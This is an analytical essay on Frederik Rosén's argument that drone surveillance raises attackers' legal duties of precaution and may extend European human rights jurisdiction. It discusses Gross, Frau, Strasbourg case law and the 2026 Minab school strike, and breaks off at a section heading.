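# Frederik Rosén on drones, control and legal responsibility

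## The article and the debate it entered

"Extremely Stealthy and Incredibly Close: Drones, Control and Legal Responsibility" is an article on the law of war by Frederik Rosén, a political scientist then at the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), a research institute in Copenhagen. It is about drones, which are aircraft flown by remote control with no crew on board. They may carry weapons or only cameras. Rosén starts from how closely a drone's operator can watch a person on the ground, rather than from the distance between them, as critics of drones often do. He argues that an armed force has greater legal obligations when it can see more.

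### Rosén and the publication history

Rosén took a doctorate in political science at the University of Copenhagen. He has been a senior researcher at DIIS and an associate professor in the university's law faculty, according to *Visiting Scholar Frederik Rosén*, a profile from Perry World House, a centre for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. He later turned to the protection of cultural property in war. He directs the Nordic Center for Cultural Heritage and Armed Conflict and advises governments and international organisations on the subject.

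In 2013, Rosén and his colleagues were writing a good deal about drones. *In the eye of the beholder* (Karlsrud and Rosén, 2013) discussed the United Nations' use of surveillance drones to protect civilians. At DIIS, *Dronerne er her!* ("The drones are here!"; Henriksen and Ringsmose, 2013), a 57-page text in Danish, covered the strategic, legal and ethical consequences of drones.

Rosén published his argument in several versions. It first appeared as a 21-page DIIS working paper, *Extremely stealthy and incredibly close* (2013), number 4 in that year's series. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* then published it as *Extremely Stealthy and Incredibly Close* (2014), in volume 19, pages 113 to 131, though the article was online before the issue's date. On 4 November 2013, Rosén summarized it in *Drone technology and international law*, a short post on the blog of Oxford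 University Press, the journal's publisher. A note under the post offered the article free for a limited time. On 1 April 2016, DIIS republished the post nearly word for word as a comment by Rosén, *Lifting the fog of war*. The comment dates the article to 2013, presumably because of the early online release.

### The debate in 2013

Stuart Casey-Maslen, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012, traces the first large-scale use of drones in armed conflict to American surveillance and reconnaissance in Vietnam. Armed drones came much later. The first remote test-firing of a missile from a Predator drone was in February 2001, according to a report reprinted in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The report describes how arming drones made strikes faster, because the aircraft that spotted a target could also attack it. By early 2012,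 Casey-Maslen writes, the Pentagon reportedly had 7,500 drones, about a third of all American military aircraft.

Drones became a public controversy because of a covert campaign by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) against al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders in north-western Pakistan. The American law professor Oren Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, cites figures from the New America Foundation, a think tank. They show ten US strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, then 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010, after which the yearly total fell to 27 by 2013. Estimates of civilian deaths conflicted, even within the foundation's own work. Its database lists 28 for 2008 and 70 for 2009, but an earlier report it published gave 175 and 120. The American government refused to discuss key parts of the programme, so outsiders could not establish the true number.

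Lawyers mostly asked whether the killings were lawful. In *Drones*, an April 2013 sketch of the legal debate, Thomas Gregory (2013) identified two main disputes: whether the United States was legally at war with the people it was hitting, and whether those people were legitimate targets. Both bear on "targeted killings" of known individuals, and even more on "signature" strikes, in which the attacker selects people by their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. International bodies also took up the question. Nils Melzer (2013) wrote a study for the European Parliament on drones, robots and human rights. In October 2013 Christof Heyns presented a report on armed drones to the UN General Assembly, which he and others later expanded into *The international law framework regulating the use of armed drones*. One question in the expanded version is whether the right to life protects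 people in territory that the striking state does not control.

In the blog summary, Rosén complains that this debate had "failed to address the legal implications arising from the increasing surveillance capabilities" of drones. In its summary of the working paper, DIIS makes the related complaint that political and academic attention had stayed on the legality and morality of single attacks.

The first complaint goes too far if taken literally, because others had noticed drones' capacity for surveillance. According to the report in the ICRC's casebook, a drone's ability to loiter and gather intelligence before a strike is a positive advantage because it can reduce the risk to civilians. Weizmann, in a 2013 text for the ICRC, also describes how a state can use armed drones to watch an area outside its borders for an extended period. Rosén's contribution was to treat good surveillance as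 a source of legal duties.

The second complaint still holds up, and other writers have made it independently. In *Drone geographies*, Derek Gregory objects that critics are preoccupied with the drone itself and lose sight of the wider military system around it. *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones* (2017), published by the disarmament group Article 36, warns that applying law to concrete cases easily leads to focusing only on each case and neglecting the cumulative effects. As late as 2022, Smith wrote that the formal legal debate tends to overlook what the technology means for the law.

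### The law in outline

Two bodies of international law matter here. International humanitarian law (IHL), which many American writers call the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. It allows attacks on enemy fighters and military objects, including some attacks that will kill civilians. But attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and call off an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

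The third limit, and the one Rosén relies on, is the duty to take precautions in attack under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan an attack must check that the target is what they think it is. They must also "take all feasible precautions" when choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. This duty is separate from the rule against excessive harm and, as Gross explains, applies even when the expected harm would not be excessive. If a commander expects a lawful attack to kill two bystanders, and waiting an hour would spare them without any military disadvantage, the commander must wait.

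What the duty of precaution requires depends largely on the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Shiri Krebs (2023), in *Above the law*, a study of aerial images in military decisions, notes that the extent of the duty depends partly on the technology available to the attacker. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, but Rosén also describes the duty as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

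Human rights law, the other body of law, applies in peace as well as war and is much stricter about killing. Except in lawful acts of war, the European Convention on Human Rights allows state agents to use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, for example to save someone from violence. But a state owes these duties only to people within its "jurisdiction", which usually means people on its own territory. Courts have extended jurisdiction to some people abroad. This "extraterritorial jurisdiction" can arise when a state has "effective control", meaning sufficient power over a foreign place. If a drone could give a state that much power, people in the area below might gain rights against that state.

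The word "responsibility" in Rosén's title has at least three meanings in international law. State responsibility is a state's liability for its own wrongful acts, including those of its armed forces. The state must stop the breach and make good the damage. Individual criminal responsibility falls on a person who commits a war crime, and it normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as the intention to attack civilians. Command responsibility falls on superiors who knew, or should have known, of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

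A state can be legally responsible for an attack even when no individual is criminally liable. Suppose an artillery unit has a surveillance drone ready to fly, leaves it on the ground, and shells a house full of civilians whom a ten-minute flight would have revealed. The state may well have breached its duty of precaution and owe compensation. The officer who gave the order has probably not committed a war crime if he was only careless. If there was no crime, the officer's superior has no command responsibility. Gross expects arguments about a duty to use drones to arise mainly in claims against states and in reports by organisations that monitor wars, because the content of the duty is still too uncertain for criminal courts to enforce.

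### What Rosén argues

The blog summary opens with a history of seeing in war, from hilltops and watchtowers through binoculars, balloons and radar to the drone, which Rosén calls "a medium of proximity and visibility". According to DIIS's summary of the working paper, the critical concept for understanding drones "is not remoteness but proximity". On this view, the operator may be on another continent, but the legally important factor is how much the operator's side can find out about the people below before it acts.

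According to the same summary, readers should think of drones as a whole surveillance and weapon system that can patrol and control territory, rather than as solitary planes. The existing debate was about whether individual missions were lawful. A network that watches a district for months also raises the question of what the state running it owes to everyone who lives there.

Rosén's principle is that "seeing and knowing triggers obligations", and he draws two legal arguments from it. First, he argues that armed forces that have drones must use them to check for civilians before an attack, whatever weapon they then use. Second, he argues that watching and striking from the air can give a state enough control over people and places abroad for human rights law to apply, much as it has in some European court rulings on states acting outside Europe.

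In Rosén's summaries of the article, an attacker's duties grow as the technology improves, and "responsibility" chiefly concerns what the attacker must do before a strike. The title, "Drones, Control and Legal Responsibility", might instead suggest an argument that distance or automation dissolves responsibility, so that nobody can fairly be held to account for a wrongful death. Rosén mentions automation only briefly. He writes that drones will be "increasingly robotized" and that weapons that select and engage targets by themselves "raise many questions", but he does not pursue those questions. He returns to surveillance, where a robotised drone that sees better strengthens the case he has already made.

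John Williams also writes about closeness, in the ethics of war. His title, *Distant Intimacy*, describes the odd relation between drone operators and their targets, who are far apart in space and yet close. Williams concludes that the established categories of just war theory cannot handle this relation well. Rosén's legal approach is more conservative. He proposes no new treaty in the blog summary, and both of his arguments apply existing rules to a new capability. This makes them easier for a government lawyer to take seriously, but it also leaves them open to the objection that the existing rules do not extend that far.

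The phrase "seeing and knowing" also implies that seeing reliably leads to knowing. Rosén writes of armed conflicts "characterized by total visibility". Krebs, who could draw on another decade of military investigations, finds that aerial images can mislead the people who watch them.

### Readers and citations

Other sites quoted the blog post within days. On 8 November 2013, *Drones In The Fog*, on Andrew Sullivan's widely read American blog, quoted at length the passage on the duty to use drones before an attack and the closing lines about the fog of war, but left out the human rights argument. The same day, *Frederik Rosén* (2013), on the British news site Anorak, quoted much of the same passage under a headline stating that humanitarian law "Says Drones Are Good". This is an easy misreading to make. A duty to look before firing constrains the attacker and does not make an otherwise unlawful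 drone strike lawful, and Rosén applies it to artillery and ground assaults as much as to drone strikes.

When DIIS republished the article in April 2016, it said the article had been among the journal's three most read every month since publication, but gave no figures. DIIS was also promoting its own researcher's work, and the period of free access must have helped. Its research database has counted 680 downloads of the working paper, against 568 for the longer Danish report by Henriksen and Ringsmose. These numbers are a poor guide to the text's influence on legal scholarship, and the database gives no citation count for the article.

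Gross, a legal scholar, cites Rosén's article twice, both times for the argument about precautions. The first citation is for the claim that states may have to exhaust every feasible means of gathering information when they doubt whether civilians are at risk, and the second is for the claim that drones remove two of the usual excuses for not checking. Gross then goes further than Rosén's summaries do, towards a duty to use armed drones as weapons. Both Gross and Krebs draw on the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt for the more general idea that a better-equipped army must meet a higher standard of care. Schmitt wrote in 1998 that the law would come under pressure to develop in that direction.

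Bloggers and Gross have given much more attention to the precautions argument than to the human rights argument, even though the catalogue entry for the journal article lists "European Convention on Human Rights" first among its keywords and does not list humanitarian law.

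## The duty to look before attacking

Rosén bases his argument about precautions on the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target. A drone makes more verification feasible, for example by watching a house for a day to see who lives there. Rosén argues that a force with drones must therefore use them to verify targets. He sees no difference between this duty and an officer's obligation to pick up the binoculars before firing the shells.

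The duty to use drones applies to attacks with any weapon, just as an officer with binoculars must look before firing any gun. Rosén expects that even ground attacks may soon be unlawful if the attacker has a drone available and does not use it. The difficulty is deciding what a commander may weigh against this duty.

### Three reasons for not looking

Rosén lists three considerations that commanders conventionally weigh against a precaution. The first is strategy, because gathering and processing information takes time and a reconnaissance flight may reveal the plan. The second is danger to the attacker's own people, such as the risk that a patrol is ambushed while checking a village. The third is danger to equipment.

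He thinks drones usually leave only the last excuse, the risk to equipment. A drone can be stealthy and quick to launch, or may already have been circling for hours, and it has no crew on board to lose. Gross, citing pages 127 to 129 of the article, likewise credits drones with removing two excuses, urgency and danger to scouts. Rosén gives prices of $3 billion for a B-2, a crewed stealth bomber, $17 million for a Reaper, a large armed drone, and $100,000 for a ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. One B-2 costs as much as 30,000 ScanEagles. A commander might reasonably refuse to risk the bomber for a better view of a target, but would have a poor excuse for refusing to risk the ScanEagle.

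This reasoning has two gaps. Rosén writes that equipment is the only thing left to weigh in most cases of "weapon engagement by drones", where the aircraft that will fire has often been overhead for a long time. He extends the duty to every weapon, but the point about time is harder to extend, since an artillery battery, for example, has to get a drone and wait for it to arrive. The prices also leave out labour, which may be scarcer than the aircraft. Gross cites a report that the American military needs about thirty people to operate a Predator or Reaper and another eighty to analyse what it sends back.

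### One battery, one drone

Gunners relied on aerial observers long before drones. A report on unarmed drones by the Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) has a chapter on artillery spotting. The report opens with a German soldier at Verdun in 1916 describing how an enemy aircraft followed lone men and French shells followed them too.

Suppose a modern battery has orders to destroy a farm building twenty kilometres away. Two days ago an informant reported that it holds ammunition. The battery has a ScanEagle ready to launch, the enemy has no air defences nearby, and the attack can take place any time before dark. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would arrive in twelve minutes. Watching for an hour risks little, because the ammunition is unlikely to move, no soldier is exposed, and even if one flight in fifty ends in a crash, the expected loss is $2,000 per flight. The commander must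 therefore fly the drone. If the camera then shows a family hanging out washing, the commander must hold fire until there is better information about what the building is.

Now suppose that guns beside the farm are shelling friendly infantry, the enemy is jamming the radio link between drones and their crews, and the brigade has sent the ScanEagle to watch a road along which another company is withdrawing. All three considerations apply again. Infantry will die while the battery waits, and recalling the drone endangers the company on the road. The battery would also probably lose the drone over the farm, and losing every other check it could have made that week matters more than losing $100,000. A commander who fires without the drone has probably not breached the duty to verify.

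That commander must still make every check that remains practicable, such as asking the infantry what they can see, finding the latest satellite image, or using radar to trace where the shells are coming from. The ban on excessive civilian harm still applies. Gross asks whether an attacker whose drones are jammed or short of crews must abandon the attack, which would give the enemy immunity, or may use crewed aircraft or unguided bombs instead. He leaves the question open. The word "feasible" supports letting the attacker use other means, provided the attacker first makes the checks that remain practicable.

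### What is possible and what is feasible

In the blog post, Rosén writes that commanders must use drones "to the greatest possible extent", which is a higher standard than the treaty's. Read literally, this would mean no attack was ever ready, since another hour of watching is nearly always possible. He presumably does not mean this, because he immediately goes on to discuss what may be weighed against precaution. He is more careful in the article, at least in the line from page 115 that Gross quotes. There he writes of "all feasible means", which keeps the treaty's term, and applies the duty "if any doubt exists" about civilian casualties. This is still demanding, since some doubt nearly always exists in a populated area.

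The blog post also shifts, from one sentence to the next, between the duty of commanders who have drones and the duty of a state that "possesses drone technology". Although the United States owned thousands of drones, it could not send enough of them to Syria and Iraq in 2014 because it was using them in Afghanistan, according to a report that Gross cites. Nobody could fairly blame a battalion commander in Iraq for that shortage. The comparison with binoculars hides this problem, because an officer carries binoculars personally and does not have to share them.

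The state might still have a duty at a higher level, in how it allocates its drones. A high command that sends every drone to find new targets and keeps none to check old ones has made a choice about precautions, and Article 57 covers planners as well as the people who fire. Rosén's summaries do not develop this version of the duty, but the objection about availability is weaker against it than against a duty on each commander.

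Rosén's argument also assumes that drones can fly freely. In 2013 the best-known drone campaigns were over places such as north-western Pakistan, where the people below had little means of stopping them. In Ukraine, both armies constantly jam and shoot down each other's drones, and some crews now steer theirs through a long fibre-optic cable because no one can jam it. The war supports Rosén on cost, since small surveillance drones have become so cheap and common there that price is hardly a reason not to look, and an artillery battery at the front will often have one to hand. But he also dismissed time and tactics as reasons not to look, because drones can be stealthy and quick to deploy, and an enemy who is hunting them takes away much of that advantage. A practicable flight may become impracticable within an hour.

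A drone that gets through may also show too little. An interviewee named Matviyuk told the Air Force Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven, the American military's AI-based targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are two years old and the software has probably improved, but they still show that flying a drone over a target is not enough to verify it. People misread drone video as well. Legal scholars have therefore begun to ask what standard a planner's intelligence must meet, in addition to which sensors the planner must use.

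### Gross's duty to choose the drone

The fullest scholarly use of Rosén's argument is in an article by Gross about a different duty. Gross imagines a commander planning an attack in a crowded city, where some civilians will probably die even if the attack is lawful, and asks whether the commander must choose an armed drone if it is the most precise weapon available.

Lawyers debated the same question about guided bombs after the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo campaign, and most concluded that existing law did not require armies to use them. Gross likewise finds no specific rule requiring armies to use drones. No treaty deals specifically with drone use in armed conflict. There is no customary rule either, since that would require states to use drones consistently and to believe that the law requires them to do so. Gross finds little such practice and no such belief.

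He then derives a duty from general principles. The law requires attackers to take positive steps to spare civilians, and he adopts the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that soldiers must deliberately try to prevent civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them. If drones are more accurate than the alternatives and kill fewer bystanders, choosing them is part of that effort. Gross admits exceptions. Pinpoint accuracy is unnecessary where there are no civilians, and a helicopter's unguided cannon can be more accurate than a laser-guided missile in a street where dust and glass interfere with the laser.

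Rosén's duty concerns the drone as a sensor and Gross's concerns it as a weapon, so an attacker can meet either duty while breaching the other. An artillery battery that watches a house with a ScanEagle drone before shelling it has met Rosén's duty, but it may have breached Gross's if an armed Reaper was available. A Reaper crew that fires at week-old coordinates without first looking at the target has used the weapon Gross prefers but breached Rosén's duty. The duties also rest on different clauses of Article 57, Rosén's on the clause about verifying targets and Gross's on the next one, about choosing weapons and methods.

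Rosén's duty is easier to defend than Gross's. The treaty already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so Rosén only has to show that flying a drone is feasible. Gross acknowledges that the law on weapons consists mostly of prohibitions, and that a duty to use a particular weapon fits awkwardly among them. His duty could also expand, and he leaves open whether a state that must use drones must also buy or develop them, or share them with states that have none. He also concedes that faulty intelligence can produce an accurate strike on the wrong target. Precision is therefore worth little unless someone has checked what the target is, as Rosén's duty requires.

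### Unequal armies, unequal duties

If an army's duties grow with its equipment, a rich state fighting a poor one must take more care than its enemy. Many lawyers dislike this, because the law of war has always applied equally to all sides. But a uniform duty to use drones would be worse. Gross points out that it would either stop states without drones from fighting, even in self-defence, or, more probably, make it impossible for them to obey the law.

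The law professor Gabriella Blum has considered an openly unequal law of war, modelled on trade and environmental agreements in which richer countries accept heavier obligations. She thinks states are unlikely to adopt one. Gross agrees, and considers it even less likely for drones because they are so unpopular. But he argues that unequal rules are unnecessary, because the single standard of what is "feasible" requires more of a better-equipped state in practice, as Schmitt had argued. Lawyers and states would work out the details case by case.

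This answers the objection about equality fairly well, and it works better for looking than for weapons. A poor army must look with what it has. But if owning drones brings duties, a state might spend its money elsewhere to avoid them, a risk that Gross notes about armed drones. The risk seems small for surveillance drones, which armies want anyway to find the enemy. A more practical weakness is that the case-by-case method depends on states explaining what they did and why.

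### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. The school was in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. It had once been part of the base, but Iran had fenced it off more than a decade before the strike, according to an Associated Press reconstruction, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children.

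Much of the evidence on who was responsible comes from anonymous officials, but all of it points to American responsibility. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that an internal military inquiry had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. One American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that this information did not spread widely enough through the military and intelligence agencies, and the people who developed the target did not know. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets at the start of the war. The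 New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the warnings were built into the platform the military used to develop its targets.

In two interviews, President Trump said that he does not think the United States hit the school and that old intelligence could "possibly" explain the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. It is unknown how many weapons hit the school or why the analyst's discovery led to no action. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Defense Secretary to explain the inaction. The role of AI is also unclear. Maven helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), but officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

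Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran*, concluded early on that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Anzalone (2026) describes in *UN Report*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission rejected the idea that a weapon meant for the base had strayed and concluded that the attackers aimed at the school building. That is compatible with the officials' account that the attackers hit the building they intended to hit but had misidentified it.

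A duty to take a fresh look would probably have required only recent satellite images at first, not a drone. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that someone had added separate entrances by early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. An analyst who opened a recent image would have had good reason to stop and ask questions. Because the target was a fixed building, analysts could have checked it weeks before the war without endangering anyone or warning Iran. None of Rosén's three considerations weighs much against such a check.

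The number of targets is the best excuse for not looking again, but it is a weak one. If a fresh look took an analyst half an hour, checking 1,000 fixed targets would take 500 hours. Eighty analysts, the number Gross says it takes to handle the output of one large drone, could finish in a little over six hours. The half-hour is only a guess, and difficult sites would take longer, but the estimate would have to be many times too low before the work became impracticable for the American military.

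A drone could have helped on the morning of the strike. The strikes on Iran began at 9.45 local time, and the provincial governor said that the school was hit an hour later, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The sky was clear, and during that hour teachers were telephoning parents to collect their children, so a camera overhead might well have shown families at the gate. It is not public whether the United States had a drone free, or whether one could have survived above a Guard base on the first day of a war. Without those facts, nobody can say that the United States breached the duty to use drones, as opposed to the wider duty to verify.

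Minab also supports placing part of the duty on the state, not only on individual commanders. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the military's list of protected sites was known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. A commander choosing targets on the first morning of a war cannot fix such a list. The outside monitors Gross relies on to clarify the duty have reported on Minab, but the state that holds most of the evidence has not.

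## When control from the air brings in human rights law

Human rights law gives victims a court where they can sue, which the law of war does not. Under the European Convention, that court is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has accepted control over a person, as well as over a place, as a ground for jurisdiction abroad. In his blog summary, Rosén argues that armed drones give a state "a degree of control over territories and persons" that easily matches some of the Court's cases, though he does not name them there. He also argues that drones sometimes allow "more effective control than boots on the ground". He spoke on "European Convention of Human Rights and the Limit to Drone Warfare" in Copenhagen in October 2013, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' entry for the *4S/EASST Annual Conference*.

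The Convention does not bind the United States, so the argument could not have applied to the US strikes in Pakistan that dominated the debate. It binds Britain and Turkey, which both use armed drones, and bound Russia until September 2022.

### What would change

IHL allows a soldier to kill an enemy fighter who is asleep, but Article 2 of the Convention, which protects the right to life, requires state agents to arrest him if they can. The exception for lawful acts of war applies only when a state has formally suspended part of its obligations, which European states have generally not done for operations abroad. Nobody yet knows how the Strasbourg judges would treat a strike that IHL permits and Article 2 forbids. A contributor to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court, points out that the judges avoided the question even in their 2025 judgment on Ukraine.

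A duty to investigate is a more certain benefit of applying human rights law. Robert Frau, who makes a case similar to Rosén's in *Unmanned Military Systems and Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Law* (2013), thinks human rights law would change little about the killing of enemy combatants. But if a drone killed a civilian, the state would have to investigate promptly and effectively, and the family could complain if it did not. The Court has already applied this duty to an airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), without deciding whether the people bombed had been within German jurisdiction.

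Frau also applies human rights law to drone surveillance. A drone that follows someone for days may violate the right to private life, even if it records nothing, because the person cannot walk out of its view as he could with a fixed camera. If he notices the drone, his constant fear of attack may amount to inhuman treatment, even if the drone is unarmed but he cannot tell. This creates a tension between Rosén's two arguments. Under the first, a commander must watch a house for as long as is feasible before shelling it, but if the second also succeeds, the state may have to justify that surveillance to the people who live there.

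### Belgrade and Basra

On 23 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the headquarters of the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Six residents of the city brought a case against the seventeen NATO members that belonged to the Convention. In *Bankovic and Others v. Belgium and 16 Other States* (2001), the Grand Chamber, the Court's most senior panel, unanimously refused to hear it. The judges held that jurisdiction is primarily territorial and that exceptions need special justification. They also rejected the applicants' proposal for a sliding scale, under which a state with a little control abroad would owe only some of the Convention's rights. On their reading, a state owed people the whole Convention or none of it, and suffering the effects of a state's act was not enough to bring someone within its jurisdiction.

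*Banković* appears to defeat Rosén's claim, since the case was about an attack from the air with no troops on the ground. But the Court later narrowed the point, explaining that *Banković* had excluded jurisdiction over "an instantaneous extraterritorial act", a phrase it repeated in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). Unlike a bomber that passes over a building once, a drone may circle above it for a week, and its crew may learn who sleeps there. If the problem in *Banković* was that the attack was over in a moment, this difference could matter.

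The next case was more useful to Rosén. Six Iraqis died in and around Basra in 2003, while Britain was an occupying power there. British soldiers shot some of them while on patrol or during a raid, and one, Baha Mousa, died in British custody. In *Case of Al-Skeini and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2011), the Grand Chamber held that all six had been within British jurisdiction. Britain had taken over some government powers, in particular responsibility for security in south-east Iraq, and it exercised authority and control over the people its soldiers killed during security operations. The judges also abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. A state must still secure every Convention right in territory it controls, but if it controls only a person, it owes that person the rights relevant to the situation.

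Rosén's claim is much more plausible with this change. If watching a valley by drone gave a state control of the territory, the state would have to guarantee free elections and schooling there, which is absurd. The idea that the state might owe the inhabitants only the right to life is less absurd.

Even so, Basra is an imperfect comparison. Drones can patrol a territory, as Rosén stresses, but British soldiers in Basra also gave orders, searched houses and arrested people. In a later case, *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), the Court found that Dutch forces in Iraq had jurisdiction over people passing through a checkpoint under their command. A drone doesn't require people to stop as a checkpoint does, and most people under one carry on with what they were doing.

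The comparison is closest where a local government lets a foreign state do its policing. In *Al-Skeini* the judges accepted that a state can have jurisdiction if it exercises public powers abroad with the local government's consent. If a government that had lost control of a province invited a European ally to patrol it with armed drones for a year and decide which suspected militants to kill, the ally would be doing part of a government's job. The ally could not use the invitation as a defence because, as *The international law framework regulating the use of armed drones* argues, one state cannot consent to another's violation of rights that belong to individuals.

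### Frau's "jurisdiction in waiting"

Frau supplies the legal steps missing from Rosén's summaries. He argues that a drone crew able to kill a person at any moment, for days on end, already has a kind of power over that person, which he calls "jurisdiction in waiting". He considers deciding who dies the "ultimate public power", so in his view a state that does it is exercising the kind of authority that mattered in Basra. He adds that the distinction between a soldier's bullet and an aircraft's missile is arbitrary from the victim's point of view. Since *Al-Skeini*, a court can apply the right to life without the rest of the Convention.

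Rosén also cites a precedent involving aircraft, *Pad and Others v. Turkey* (2007), in which fire from Turkish helicopters had killed a group of Iranians near the border. The Court held that the men were within Turkish jurisdiction, without needing to settle which side of the border they had been on.

Frau admits that his view needs a limit, because the word "jurisdiction" in the Convention would have no effect if every act abroad that could violate someone's rights created jurisdiction. Under his limit, a state has jurisdiction only if it can instantly exercise public power in a way that would normally violate a human right, whether it does so depends only on its own will, and the situation lasts for a "not negligible length of time".

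The condition about time separates a drone from the bomber over Belgrade, but Frau is not quite consistent about it. In a footnote he denies that duration is an integral part of jurisdiction and treats it as something that makes control more effective. He also does not say how long is long enough. A Reaper that circles for three days would presumably qualify, but a small drone that finds a man and kills him within two minutes presumably would not, even though the man is just as helpless. The condition about the state's will excludes places where the enemy can jam the drone or shoot it down, so Frau's theory fits a campaign like the one in Pakistan much better than a war between two armies.

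Frau's theory depends mainly on the power to strike, while Rosén's principle that "seeing and knowing triggers obligations" would seem to cover a state that only watches. *The Exercise of State Power over Migrants at Sea*, an article on border control in the Mediterranean, comes closer to Rosén's principle. It proposes that remote technologies, including surveillance drones, can amount to effective control when states use them to manage migrants' journeys. But these states use what they see to exercise power over people, so the article does not show that seeing alone triggers obligations.

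### War as chaos

In January 2021 the Grand Chamber decided *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, a case about the five-day war of August 2008. Georgia's complaints included Russian bombing and shelling. The judges held that Russia had no jurisdiction over the people its forces attacked during those five days. They reasoned that when two armies are fighting for an area "in a context of chaos", neither controls it, and the chaos also rules out control over individuals. The Court had found jurisdiction in some earlier shootings abroad, but the judges set these aside as "isolated and specific acts", according to a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021).

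The European Court of Human Rights' 2021 decision in Georgia v Russia (II) was a serious setback for Rosén's claim as it applies to large wars. It also had strange results. A contributor to Strasbourg Observers (2021) pointed out that soldiers who cross a border and detain someone must respect the Convention, while soldiers who kill the same person in a large attack may not have to. Longobardo and Wallace (2022), in *The 2021 ECtHR Decision in Georgia v Russia (II) and the Application of Human Rights Law to Extraterritorial Hostilities*, found the reasoning unconvincing and suspected that non-legal considerations had driven it.

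Rosén might instead have challenged the judges' assumption that battle is too confused for anyone to be in control. He had predicted wars of "total visibility" in which drones would remove that confusion. An army that can follow each vehicle on a road is not obviously acting in chaos, even if the enemy is shooting back. This is probably the best use of his argument against the 2021 judgment, though it would help less in a war where both sides are blinding each other's drones. It also would not change how the judgment applies to single strikes on watched individuals, since those are about as isolated and specific as military force gets.

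### The 2025 judgment on Ukraine

The Court returned to the question on 9 July 2025. Ukraine complained about Russian attacks between 2014 and 2022, many on places that Russia did not hold, and the Netherlands complained about the shooting down of flight MH17. Twenty-six other states intervened. This time the Grand Chamber held that people affected by Russia's attacks anywhere in Ukraine had been within Russian jurisdiction until Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. Another contributor to Strasbourg Observers (2025) called this "a watershed moment". According to the Court's *Q&A* (2025) on the judgment, the Court can now move on to about 9,500 applications from individuals affected by the conflict, although Russia has said that it will not pay.

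The judges distinguished *Georgia v. Russia (II)* rather than overruling it. Russia had planned its attacks over years, on a vast scale, to take Ukrainian territory from Ukraine's government, and the judges found this "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". They held that by attacking in this way, Russia had assumed "a degree of responsibility" for the people it hit, which was enough to establish authority and control over them even where Russia lacked effective control of the ground.

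The Court has moved a long way towards Rosén's result. In 2013 a lawyer would have had difficulty arguing that a missile strike on a distant city brought its victims under the Convention. A Grand Chamber judgment now applies the Convention to years of such strikes. But the judges based jurisdiction on Russia's planning and its aim of conquest, not on how well it could see the people it was attacking. A European state that used drones to kill suspected terrorists abroad, with no wish to take territory, could therefore argue that the judgment does not apply to it. That reading is possible, though it would be odd if a state owed less to the people it attacks because it does not want their land.

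Rosén's concern with looking does appear in the part of the judgment about MH17. The Court found that Russia had violated the right to life of those on board, partly because nobody had taken measures to verify the target before the missile was fired. Jurisdiction, however, came from Russia's control of the ground below, not from that failure.

A more useful passage for Rosén is the European Court of Human Rights' list of situations in which force abroad can create jurisdiction without detention. One is "physical power and control over the victim's life in a situation of proximate targeting". The phrase refers to *Carter v. Russia* (2021), on the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, in London by men who sat at a table with him. A drone pilot two thousand kilometres away fails the test if "proximate" means physically close, but may meet it if the word means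 singling out one person and watching him until he dies. On the second reading, a court could use Rosén's claim that drones are a technology of proximity as a legal argument.

The war in Ukraine would have supplied the facts for such a case. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry reported that Russian drone operators around Kherson had followed and killed individual civilians they could see on their screens. But the European Court of Human Rights cannot rule on those attacks, because they came after Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

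### Ramstein and the duty to protect

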